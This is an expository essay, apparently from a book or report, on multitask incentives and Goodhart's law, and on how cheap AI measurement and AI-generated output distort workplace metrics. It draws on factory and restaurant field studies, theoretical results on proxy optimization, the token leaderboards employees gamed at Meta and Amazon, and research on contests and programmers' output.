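The model's central prediction is hard to test, because a researcher has to observe the quality that the employer can't. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did this at five factories in Fujian, in southeastern China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories recorded each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the goods for quality and did not record who had made the faulty ones. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to a worker.

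Each session usually lasted three days. After a baseline round, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24 percent higher than normal output. The bonus came to around 40 percent of base pay. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the two groups swapped. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

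Output rose by 25.6 percent over the baseline with the bonus and by 9.4 percent with the encouraging letter alone, so the money accounted for about 16 percentage points of the increase. But the defect rate was 72 percent higher under the bonus than under the letter, because the workers had gone faster by taking less care.

The size of the effect depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. Workers on a flat hourly wage increased output by 29 percent, and their defect rate nearly doubled. Workers already on a piece rate, a set sum per unit, increased output by only 3.7 percent, and the change in their defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues reported the same contrast when they published the study in 2018. They expected it from their version of the model, because workers on piece rates have already shifted much of their effort toward quantity, so a further reward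 shifts less.

Teachers, nurses and officials typically earn salaries, like the workers in the factories where quality fell. If cheap AI measurement leads their employers to introduce performance pay, the first bonus may do more damage than later increases. The comparison between factories is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because the researchers assigned the bonuses at random but the factories had chosen their own pay systems. Other differences between the factories could explain part of the gap. The defect rate may also still have been low after nearly doubling, and Hong and colleagues did not ask whether the bonus was profitable.

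### When quality held up

Most earlier studies had found little or no diversion. Hong and colleagues list field experiments by Shearer, by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, and by Hossain and List in which rewards for quantity left quality unchanged. In another, by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, workers on piece rates produced higher-quality work than those on a flat wage. Several studies of ordinary company records give the theory some support, but the effects tend to be small.

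Hong and colleagues think the usual explanation is that the employer could see the quality of the work. Hossain and List had done their study in one of the same Chinese factories, but on tasks where managers could observe quality. In Edward Lazear's study of a company that replaced car windshields, workers on piece rates had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. When Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid reviewers at an economics journal to submit reports early, the reports arrived faster. The reviewers' advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their comments to the articles' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

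In several of these cases, workers kept quality up without being paid extra for it, apparently because they knew that someone who mattered to them might notice if it fell. This suggests that if AI gave managers even a rough view of work they couldn't see before, employees might stop neglecting it, even without bonuses. But the inference rests on comparing different workplaces, and some of the studies used temporary workers. Quality in the factory experiments was also easy to judge, since an inspector can see that a label is missing from a box. A manager who reads a transcript may not recognize bad pension advice.

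A reward can also improve the unmeasured task if the two tasks are complementary, meaning that doing more of one makes the other easier. A district nurse who earns more for each home visit spends more time in her patients' homes, where she can notice with little extra effort that a patient has stopped eating. Complementary tasks have a negative g in the formula. With the same values as before and g = −0.5, an exact count and a reward of 1 raise effort on the measured task by 1.33, as in the table, but effort on the other task rises by 0.67. The forgetful employer gains 2. An employer who remembered the second task would set the reward at 2, twice what the first task is worth in itself, and gain 2.67.

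Whether rewarding measured work draws effort from unmeasured duties depends on whether doing one makes the other easier for the worker. Customers may value fast service and sound advice more in combination, but an adviser rewarded for speed may still give less careful advice unless working quickly makes it easier for her to be careful. This can vary by job and change as the reward rises. A nurse who makes a few more visits a day may notice more, but one who is rushing between houses will not.

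### Monitoring theft in restaurants

Some monitoring tracks only harmful behavior, not useful work. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied software that looked for theft by waiters, such as taking a customer's cash and then canceling the sale in the computer, in 392 American restaurants from five chains. The software sent managers a weekly report of the most blatant cases. The supplier installed it in one restaurant after another, in an order based on where its staff were working rather than on which restaurants had the most theft. This let the researchers compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting for it.

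Identifiable theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant, while weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7 percent. The drop in identifiable theft is far too small to explain the rise in revenue, so either the waiters were selling more or the software was deterring a great deal of theft that it couldn't identify. Drink sales rose by about 10 percent, which fits either explanation because most of the theft involved drinks. Average tips also rose slightly as a share of the bill, which suggests better service. Most of the change came from waiters who stayed in their jobs, although those with a record of theft were more likely to leave.

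Pierce and colleagues interpret the results with the same multitask model. Waiters can earn extra money by stealing or by selling more and serving customers better. When stealing became riskier, they put more effort into selling. In the version published in 2015, Pierce and colleagues report that the restaurants gained and the waiters' legitimate tip income rose.

The restaurants differ from the pension company in two ways. The software discouraged a harmful activity, theft, so waiters could put that effort into more useful work, and customers were already rewarding that work through tips. The researchers think the gains probably depended on tipping. On a flat wage, a waiter who stopped stealing would have had less reason to sell another dessert. An employer who wants the same result from AI therefore has to know which activities do harm and reward the useful ones in some way other than the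 monitoring.

### Weak incentives, separate jobs and rules

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe several ways for employers to protect work that they can't measure, and the most direct is to weaken the rewards for work that they can. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial clients often do. They argue that commercial buildings are more standardized, so the client can check the quality, while a homeowner who rewarded speed would lose the attention to detail and helpful advice that she can't write into a contract. They acknowledge that homeowners may also avoid these bonuses because they often change their plans, which would void the deadline.

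Employers can also give one person all the work that is easy to measure and another all the work that is hard to measure. They can then tie the first person's pay closely to results and pay the second a steadier wage, and neither has a reason to neglect part of her job. But this works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a factory worker may always be able to work faster by taking less care on the same piece, and the pension company can't have one adviser answer the calls while another takes care over them.

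A third remedy is to limit what else an employee can do with her time. An office may ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of the day. Such limits are most useful where pay is weakly tied to results, since little else draws the employee back to her work. Holmström argues in his lecture that bureaucratic rules, though unpopular, are often a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well. Software that tracks working hours could support such limits without any bonus. The rules can also be wasteful, because the employer bans the activities that most easily take up too much time, and these may be more valuable than the ones it allows.

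Keeping bonuses weak may not protect unmeasured duties if the numbers remain visible. Holmström points out that employees want to impress the people who decide on their promotions, and that they learn from performance indicators what management wants. He thinks these indicators can have a surprisingly strong effect even with modest bonuses or none, and that even a change in the accounting system can alter how people behave. The Chinese workers who produced 9 percent more after a letter and no money fit this view. A company that shows managers each adviser's call scores may therefore draw effort away from careful advice before it pays any bonuses. Employers can reduce the effect by limiting what superiors see, or by basing raises and promotions on seniority, but then the scores also do less to reward the advisers who work hardest.

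## Which forms of Goodhart's law apply to institutions

A call score can mislead the pension company even if no adviser knows it exists. A proxy can stop tracking a goal because people divert effort to the proxy, but choosing people or offices by an imperfect number can be enough. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways this happens. They imagine a regulator, meaning anyone who steers a system by a number, who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy. In the simplest case, the regulator accepts whatever scores above some threshold and rejects the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when this kind of pressure makes the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal collapse.

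Scott Garrabrant had illustrated the four forms in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using height as a proxy for skill at basketball:

- Regressional: height helps, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse.
- Extremal: the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
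- Causal: someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller will be disappointed.
- Adversarial: hopeful players may lie about their height.

### Luck in the score

Suppose a health authority scores its clinics on how well their patients recover. Each score is the quality of the clinic's care plus luck, such as a year of unusually healthy patients. Luck varies as much between clinics as quality does, and both follow a bell curve. A clinic that scores 4 points above average is then probably both good and lucky, and the best estimate is that its care is 2 points above average. In general, when score and quality are both measured relative to the average, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the variance of quality and divided by the combined variance of quality and luck. *New paper* (2018), a summary of the taxonomy by the AI research institute MIRI, makes the broader point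 that when a proxy consists of the goal plus noise, a large score predictably overstates the goal.

Garrabrant considers this regressional form the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. The authority should still prefer the clinic with the highest score, since it has the highest expected quality. The relationship between score and quality hasn't changed, so "collapse" is an odd word for what happens. Problems arise when the authority takes the score at face value. If it sends advisers to a clinic that scored 4 below average, next year's score will probably be about 2 below, even if the advisers did nothing useful.

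Garrabrant suggests using one proxy to choose and a second, whose errors are independent of the first's, to estimate how good the choice was. The authority could pick clinics by their recovery scores and then have inspectors visit the ones it picked. Two language models reading the same records would be a poor pair, because they may make the same mistakes.

### Scores outside the usual range

At the pension company, among advisers whose calls last between six and fifteen minutes, those with shorter calls may well be better, because they know the rules and don't have to look them up. But the adviser with the shortest calls of all may be hanging up on customers. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A manager can run into it by picking the adviser with the shortest calls, even if no one is trying to shorten them.

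Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The regulator may have learned a relationship that is roughly right in the ordinary range but too simple beyond it. Or the relationship itself may change beyond that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in a storm stronger than it was built for, so the usual link between the reading and the damage no longer holds.

In Garrabrant's mathematical version, two quantities, U and V, usually rise together, but every possible point lies within a distance n of zero. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the largest U. With few draws, this finds points that are high on both. With enough draws, the chosen point lies close to U = n, where V must be near 0, even though U and V are still correlated across all the points. Garrabrant's remedy is to choose an option with a high score that is still within the range where people learned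 to trust the score.

### Correlations that aren't causes

A benefits agency might notice that offices where clerks write long case notes make fewer wrong decisions, because careful clerks do both. If it then orders every clerk to write longer notes, the notes will get longer but the decisions will stay as they were, because the order doesn't make clerks more careful. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Garrabrant's test for it is that the problem disappears if the regulator only selects by the proxy and doesn't try to change it. The agency could safely have used note length to choose which offices to inspect.

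Manheim and Garrabrant add that a regulator can disrupt a relationship even when she understands it fully. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills has to remember that many windmills will slow the wind. Similarly, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills can weaken the link between students' results on two different tests. The students may be no worse off, but the school now learns less about them from the tests.

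### People who respond to the score

Only the adversarial form requires another person with their own goals. Garrabrant regards it as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by the source of that person's motive.

In the cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive to game the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras for the money. Other examples are the Wells Fargo employees who opened accounts without telling customers and the gaming of hospital waiting times.

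In other cases the person already has a motive and uses the regulator's measure to serve it. Manheim and Garrabrant think this comes closest to Campbell's law. For example, an employment agency might renew contracts for the branches that place the most jobseekers. A branch's figure depends on how well it helps people and on how easy it is to find work nearby. A contractor that wants to save money offers its cheapest service in towns with plenty of jobs. Those branches still place many people, so the agency ends up selecting the cheap service.

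People under pressure can improve the system instead of distorting anything, as Chin notes in *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think*. The adversarial form of the law becomes more likely when distorting the number is easier than doing the work, or when people have little control over the result.

### What AI changes

AI can make measurement denser, with more observations of each person or office, and faster, with less time between an action, its score and a decision. Scores can also become more widely shared, when many offices use the same one or when the people being scored can see it. The entries in this table are deductions from the four mechanisms, not findings.

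| Form | What it needs | Denser measurement | Faster measurement | Wider sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection by an imperfect score | Shrinks, except for bias in the scoring | Little change | Grows as the regulator compares more units |
| Extremal | Selection or pressure far outside the usual range | Little change | Grows if decisions keep pushing the score up | Grows as the regulator compares more units |
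| Causal | A regulator who acts on the proxy | Could go either way | Grows if she acts before results are in | Grows as more offices copy the mistake |
| Adversarial | Another person with a reason to care about the score | Grows if people see their scores | Grows | Grows |

Taking more measurements reduces the effect of luck on scores. If software collects four times as many independent observations per clinic, the variance of luck falls to a quarter, and a clinic that scores 4 above average is now probably 3.2 above average in quality. The extra observations don't reduce bias in the software.

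Comparing more units has the opposite effect. The best score among 10 clinics is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and among 1,000 it is about 3.2. The winners of a nationwide ranking will therefore have more luck in their scores than the winners of a small one, and are more likely to be strange cases like the adviser who hangs up.

The causal form occurs when an agency targets a measure that accompanies good results without causing them. Software that searches thousands of recorded variables will find many such measures. The same records make it easier to try a change in a few offices first, but a trial is useful only if the agency can measure the goal itself in those offices.

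AI measurement probably has its largest effect on gaming. An adviser whose reviewer checks ten of her calls each week has ten chances to learn what raises her score, but she has 200 if software scores all 200 of her calls and shows her the results. A phrase that raises scores at one company will also raise them at another that uses the same model, and AI can help her produce whatever scores well. Garrabrant suggests that an employer may avoid this by not telling employees which metrics it uses, much as Askonas thought that the body count would have remained a useful measure if it had been kept secret. Giving every employee a dashboard removes that protection.

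### Goods that the proxy leaves out

Many proxies leave out part of the goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed the effects of continually optimizing such a proxy. In their model, a robot optimizes the proxy for a human, but the same mathematics would apply to an institution whose every decision raises its score on the proxy.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person values several features of the world and prefers more of each. Each feature has a minimum level, and every feature uses some of a limited supply of resources. The proxy rises with some of the features and ignores the rest. They prove that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise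 the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The site's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and quality, and none of the four can fall below zero, optimization ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the example, the total rose at first, leveled off and then fell quickly, whichever features they put in the proxy.

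The theorem doesn't establish that this is always bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. If a unit of resources always does more good when spent on the counted feature, then driving the others to their floors is right. So they prove a second result, in which value falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, a property they call compactness. Second, at least one omitted feature must have a low enough floor that things can get very bad before it stops falling. The reviewers were mostly positive, but NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records doubts about how the results apply to current real-world settings.

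Whether institutions cut the omitted goods to the minimum depends on who does the optimizing. In the multitask model, the adviser cut back on care only up to a point, because she took some pleasure in conscientious work. The theorem describes a process that gives the omitted goods no weight. A hospital staffed by nurses who care about their patients is some distance from that process, though a scheduling program that sets their hours by a cost target is closer to it.

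### When the result is worse than the start

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objects that it is too weak in one way, since the harm appears only if some floor happens to be low enough. It is also too strong, because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can surely fail in such cases too. He proposes two replacements:

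- Minimal Balance: in every possible state where true value is as high as it can be, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and every possible state where that feature is at its floor is worse than the start.

Optimizing the proxy can't end in the best state under Minimal Balance, and under Actual Balance it ends in a worse state than it began in. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. At first its research improves, but then its members start submitting variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Actual Balance only requires that someone can say which states are better than others, so it applies even if nobody can put a number on good research.

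Neth also works through a case with two goods, x and y, which he calls happiness and beauty. They could equally be the pension company's calls and the care its advisers take. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither good can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. Neth doesn't specify the route optimization takes, so the table follows one possible route from (3, 3), on which the company raises x as far as it can before cutting y.

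| Step | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Raise x with y unchanged | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut y to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut y to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cut y to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last step reduces care by one unit to add less than a tenth of a unit of calls, yet x still rises. Value has fallen from 6 to about 4.25.

Under the same target, a company starting from (2, 2) is well short of its limit, so it can raise x to 4 without changing y, and value rises from 4 to 6. Value then declines as before, but stops at 4.25, slightly above where it started. Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, while Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). In this model, a fixed target leaves a badly run institution a little better off and does lasting damage to a well-run one.

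Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the best possible value minus the value that the proxy leads to. Here the loss is about 2.4, so measuring both goods and pursuing their sum would be worthwhile if it cost the company less than that. Optimists about AI are in effect expecting the cost of measuring care to fall far enough for this to be worthwhile.

These results describe where optimization ends but not how long it takes. Neth acknowledges that we may die before the long run arrives, but says it would be foolish to rely on that. On the route in the table, a manager who left after the first step could honestly report success.

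### Changing the proxy, or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. They define a feature's sensitivity as the value of a little more of it divided by the resources that would take. At the second step in the table, an extra bit of x takes 1.5 times as many resources as an extra bit of y, so y has the higher sensitivity. A manager who then switched the target to y would raise value again until the two goods were equal. The method works only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. Software that acts on scores automatically makes it harder for people to react in time.

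Neth objects that the manager must be able to measure every feature when its turn comes. She must also know the sensitivities, which requires measuring the goal itself, and if she could do that she would have little need for a proxy. The process also reaches the best possible state only if every feature outside the current proxy stays constant, though nobody may be able to observe those features. Neth accepts that changing proxies can help. Using several at once can also help, but the set may still miss something that nobody can measure.

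Neth's other remedy is less demanding. The manager pursues the best proxy she has, watches whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stops when they get worse. In the example, a manager who noticed the decline at once would stop at a value of 6.58, almost the best possible. Neth thinks this is a plausible rule for public policy.

Dropping a failing proxy depends on noticing the failure in time, and the effects can be slow to appear. In the German forests, for example, the first crop of spruce did very well. Unrelated events can also make the effects hard to identify. A flu epidemic may worsen results just as a hospital adopts a new target, or an unrelated improvement may hide the damage. Even when everyone can see that a proxy is failing, Neth points out, there may be legal or institutional reasons to continue using it.

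### Too much efficiency, or the wrong measure

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, makes a broader claim in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022). His "strong version" of Goodhart's law holds that if people optimize a proxy effectively, results on the real goal will end up much worse than if they had done nothing. He takes the idea from overfitting. Engineers want a model to do well on new examples, but they train it on a fixed set. At first it improves on both, but if training goes on too long, it often gets worse on new examples while still improving on the old. Sohl-Dickstein thinks that schools overfit to tests in the same way, and researchers to publication bonuses.

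This is too strong as a general law, because the outcome can depend on the starting point. Neth's company ends up worse off if it starts at (3, 3) but better off if it starts at (2, 2). Machine learning has exceptions too. In one of Sohl-Dickstein's own demonstrations, a curve with ten adjustable parameters passes through all ten data points but swings wildly between them, while a curve with 10,000 parameters passes through them all and stays smooth. He acknowledges that more capacity often cures overfitting, but he doesn't recommend making institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals in the hope of a similar result.

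Engineers can also keep some examples out of training, test the model on them, and stop training when the results get worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting. Most institutions have no equivalent. A school, for example, would need a good measure of education that nobody was teaching toward.

Dan Davies, who writes a newsletter about management and economics, thinks many supposed cases of Goodhart's law have a simpler explanation. In *goodhart as epistemologist* he argues that the law, in Goodhart's own wording, concerns proxies, such as the money supply, for the hidden workings of a complex system, not measures in general. A thermostat targets the temperature, which remains a good measure. A government trying to eliminate smallpox can judge its progress by the number of infections. Davies thinks "teaching to the test" is a misleading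 name for failing to test the outcomes that schools want.

Davies notes in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* (2026) that Goodhart advised on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which marked the start of modern inflation targeting. The country gave its central bank a single goal, inflation of 0 to 2 percent a year, as Conversable Economist's *New Zealand the birthplace of inflation targeting* (2025) recounts. So Goodhart can hardly have believed that every target ruins its measure.

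Davies is right about the history, and right that an institution should measure the outcome itself when it can. His argument is weaker for goods like education or pension advice, where the outcome may take decades to appear. One reader replied to him that nobody can really test what we want education to achieve, at least on the scale of a modern society. For such goods, telling institutions to measure the right thing doesn't solve the problem, because the difficulty is finding a way to measure it.

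Davies's practical advice, borrowed from the management theorist Stafford Beer, is that a manager should agree with a unit on what it will produce and what resources it may use, and then let the unit decide how. He says that a manager who worries about Goodhart's law is probably measuring what goes on inside the unit because she doesn't trust the people in it. AI has made measures of this kind cheap, such as whether an adviser apologized, how long she spent on a call and which questions she asked. If Davies is right, Goodhart's law applies to fewer cases than its popular version claims, but those cases include most of what AI has made cheap to measure.

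He concedes that few managers can delegate everything to people they fully trust. For the others, he favors using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating them as reasons to investigate rather than as triggers for high-stakes action.

Even direct measures of an outcome need protection from manipulation. Another reader of Davies pointed out that a government knows only the number of smallpox cases that doctors detect and report, and that it could lower this number by testing less. Commenters on the post also recommended measures that people can't easily influence except by doing the job. A central bank can be held accountable for the inflation rate, but it would be unwise to let it compile the statistics.

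## When AI also makes the measured output cheap to produce

Many documents used to be fairly safe measures of work because they took so long to fake. Suppose a city pays building inspectors for each report they file. An inspector needs two hours to visit a building and one to write the report. Inventing a report with consistent measurements and defects would take her four hours, so she makes the visit, and the city can count each report as a visit without checking.

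A language model that can turn her notes into a report in five minutes can also write a plausible report without any notes. An honest report now takes her two hours and five minutes, and an invented one takes five minutes. The number of reports was informative because inventing one took longer than doing the work honestly. If the model had only halved both times, an honest report would still have been quicker, and the city could have learned as much from the number as before.

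When AI produces the work instead of scoring it, the same loss can affect a code change, a job application or a count of how much someone uses AI.

### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. In 2026 Meta and Amazon counted the tokens their employees used as a sign of who was adopting AI. The count was a reasonable guide while people typed their own requests, but an AI agent can carry out tasks unattended and use tokens all day.

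The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* cites reporting by The Information that Meta had made AI use a "core expectation" in performance reviews. An internal leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models, ranked the 250 heaviest users and awarded badges such as "Token Legend". The top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*. That averages more than 100,000 tokens a second, which only automated agents could manage. Employees did inflate their use, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", though the top user's total doesn't show that the work was pointless.

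Meta closed the board in April. IBTimes UK's *Meta Engineer Burned $500K a Month on AI Tokens*, which relies partly on an anonymous poster, gives the date as April 8. Meta said it closed the board because employees had shared the board's data outside the company, and didn't mention gaming.

In early May, the Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week and was tracking their token use on internal leaderboards. Employees told the paper that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, to automate unnecessary tasks and raise their counts, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Officially, the counts played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said that managers were looking at them.

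By mid-June Amazon had shut down KiroRank, a leaderboard that a group of employees had built informally. A spokesperson confirmed the closure to Business Insider, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the board was well intended but had led to extra costs. The company now tracks "normalized deployments", meaning AI-generated code that is useful, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Individual teams can still measure how much their members use AI. In October Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers, which now say that AI metrics are flawed but still count them, as Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*.

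In May, Meta began laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 of them sued, alleging that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly by token dashboards, keystroke data and algorithmically assisted rankings (CBS News, *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*). All 26 had taken protected leave, and they argue that someone on leave can't accumulate these numbers. Meta replied that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions, but that doesn't rule out that those people consulted token dashboards.

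On July 17 Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs for the group as a whole. He made an exception for four employees on company-sponsored visas and ordered Meta to explain why it had picked them, according to Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*. He left room to reconsider if more evidence emerges about AI's role, according to Free Press Journal's *'Cannot Stop Job Cuts'*. His order doesn't settle whether the allegations are true.

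In September Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to judge their impact. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that WIRED confirmed this with three employees who had received the message. The new review guidelines also drop "usage of AI" as a criterion and "AI Native" as a rating. A Meta spokesman called the change a clarification and said the company had never used labels like "AI Native" in performance reviews. Some employees disagree, and the lawsuit lists "AI-native" ratings among the inputs to the layoffs.

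Most of what we know about the gaming comes from anonymous employees, and nobody has published a count of how many took part. Still, people at Amazon gamed the measure even though it was officially separate from reviews, which fits Holmström's view that visible numbers influence behavior even when no bonus depends on them.

The failure of token counts was also unusually visible, because the company paid for every wasted token. Meta warned employees that internal AI use alone was on track to cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and it plans to introduce token budgets in 2027. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use by June. These companies had a financial reason to correct the problem within months, but the city in the example does not, because an invented inspection report costs it no more than a real one.

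### Why a contest can stop sorting people

Token counts measure how much AI someone uses, so it's hardly surprising that AI could inflate them. Employers care more about measures of performance, such as a coding test for job applicants. In *Performance Manipulation* (2026), Qiu, Yu and Xu model a contest in which a candidate can raise her score in two ways:

- Creative effort, such as finding a new approach to a problem, adds more to her score the more able she is.
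- Mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code or trying many settings until one works, adds the same for everyone, and better AI makes each unit of it add more.

The employer wants the creative effort but sees only the total score. Candidates compete for prizes awarded by rank, and they also benefit from a higher score regardless of rank. Each aims for a particular score and reaches it with the least effort by putting each additional hour wherever it raises her score the most.

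An illustration with invented numbers shows what better AI does. Let ability be 1 for one candidate and 2 for another, and suppose both work for three hours. If a is creative effort, b is mechanistic effort and g is the capability of AI, let the average score be

ability × ln(1 + a) + g × ln(1 + b)

Because of the logarithms, each additional hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The best split of the three hours then depends on g.

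| AI capability | Creative hours, less able candidate | Creative hours, more able candidate | Score, less able | Score, more able | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 2.92 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 5.55 | 5.84 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 11.09 | 11.09 | 0 |

At an AI capability of 8, even the more able candidate does best by spending all her time on mechanistic work. Ability no longer affects how hard it is to reach a given score, so both candidates get the same score. Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Below a lower threshold of AI capability, more able people always aim for higher scores, and above an upper threshold everyone aims for the same one. Between the thresholds, the less able aim for the same score, while the most able still aim higher. Luck also affects scores in their model, so a gap as small as 0.29 could be hard to see. Meanwhile,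 scores go up, so an employer who watches only the average would think that candidates had improved.

Much of this result comes from the assumptions that the return to mechanistic effort grows without limit as AI improves and that AI adds nothing to the return on creative effort. If AI also made an able person's ideas more valuable, for example by letting her test more of them, scores could still distinguish people by ability. Qiu and colleagues also note that working with AI may make people more able, which would raise the upper threshold, or relying on it may make them less able, which would lower it.

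They recommend tests that depend more on creative work, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar system, and larger differences between the top prizes and the rest. Larger prizes make people work harder, and because mechanistic effort has diminishing returns, some of the extra work is creative. This differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken rewards when a measure misses part of the job, because creative effort raises the score here, whereas careful advice did not raise the pension adviser's.

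In the example, if both candidates worked five hours at a capability of 8, the more able one would spend 0.4 hours on creative work and the less able one would still spend none. The prizes would therefore mostly lead to more mechanistic work. If the job also includes duties that the score ignores, larger prizes would draw effort away from those too.

### The test on Kaggle

Qiu and colleagues tested the model on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction software. They used 28 contests from 2010 to 2021 and nearly 1,500 scripts contestants had made public. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, broke each script into techniques and labeled each one creative or mechanistic. For example, taking the logarithm of a variable is mechanistic, and working out passengers' social status from the titles in their names is creative.

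Kaggle ranks some users as experts based on how many people upvote the code they share. Experts used 1.87 creative techniques per entry and other contestants used 0.85, but some of that gap arises because the two groups entered different contests. The fairer comparison is within the same contest, where other contestants used 0.91 creative techniques and experts used 0.41 more, a difference of about 45 percent. Both groups used about the same number of mechanistic techniques within a contest, and experts' entries scored 3.6 points higher on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfection gets 100.

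These results support the assumption that creative effort, unlike mechanistic effort, distinguishes able people. But only about 3 percent of entries had public code, and contestants who share code may differ from the rest. When a larger model rechecked the techniques labeled creative, it agreed with 63 percent of the labels. The researchers used the larger model's label where the two disagreed, but they didn't recheck techniques labeled mechanistic, so some creative ones may have been missed. People can also earn upvotes by sharing helpful code, which isn't the same as ability.

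All the contests took place before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The data therefore show that scores separated experts from others when AI was weak, as the model predicts. They do not test the collapse that the model predicts at high AI capability.

### More code, and what it is worth

Two studies from 2026 show how measures of programmers' output have changed since then. Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits. They submit larger sets of changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the shared code. A release is a packaged version that others can use.

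In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

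| Measure | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The multiples shrink as the measure gets closer to finished software. A manager who used lines of code to estimate how much software her team released would now overstate its growth about thirteenfold, even if nobody were gaming the measure. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks in reviewing code and deciding what to release, which people still have to do and which AI has sped up much less.

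The study also covers four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people are slow to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a single software company that made one of these measures a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

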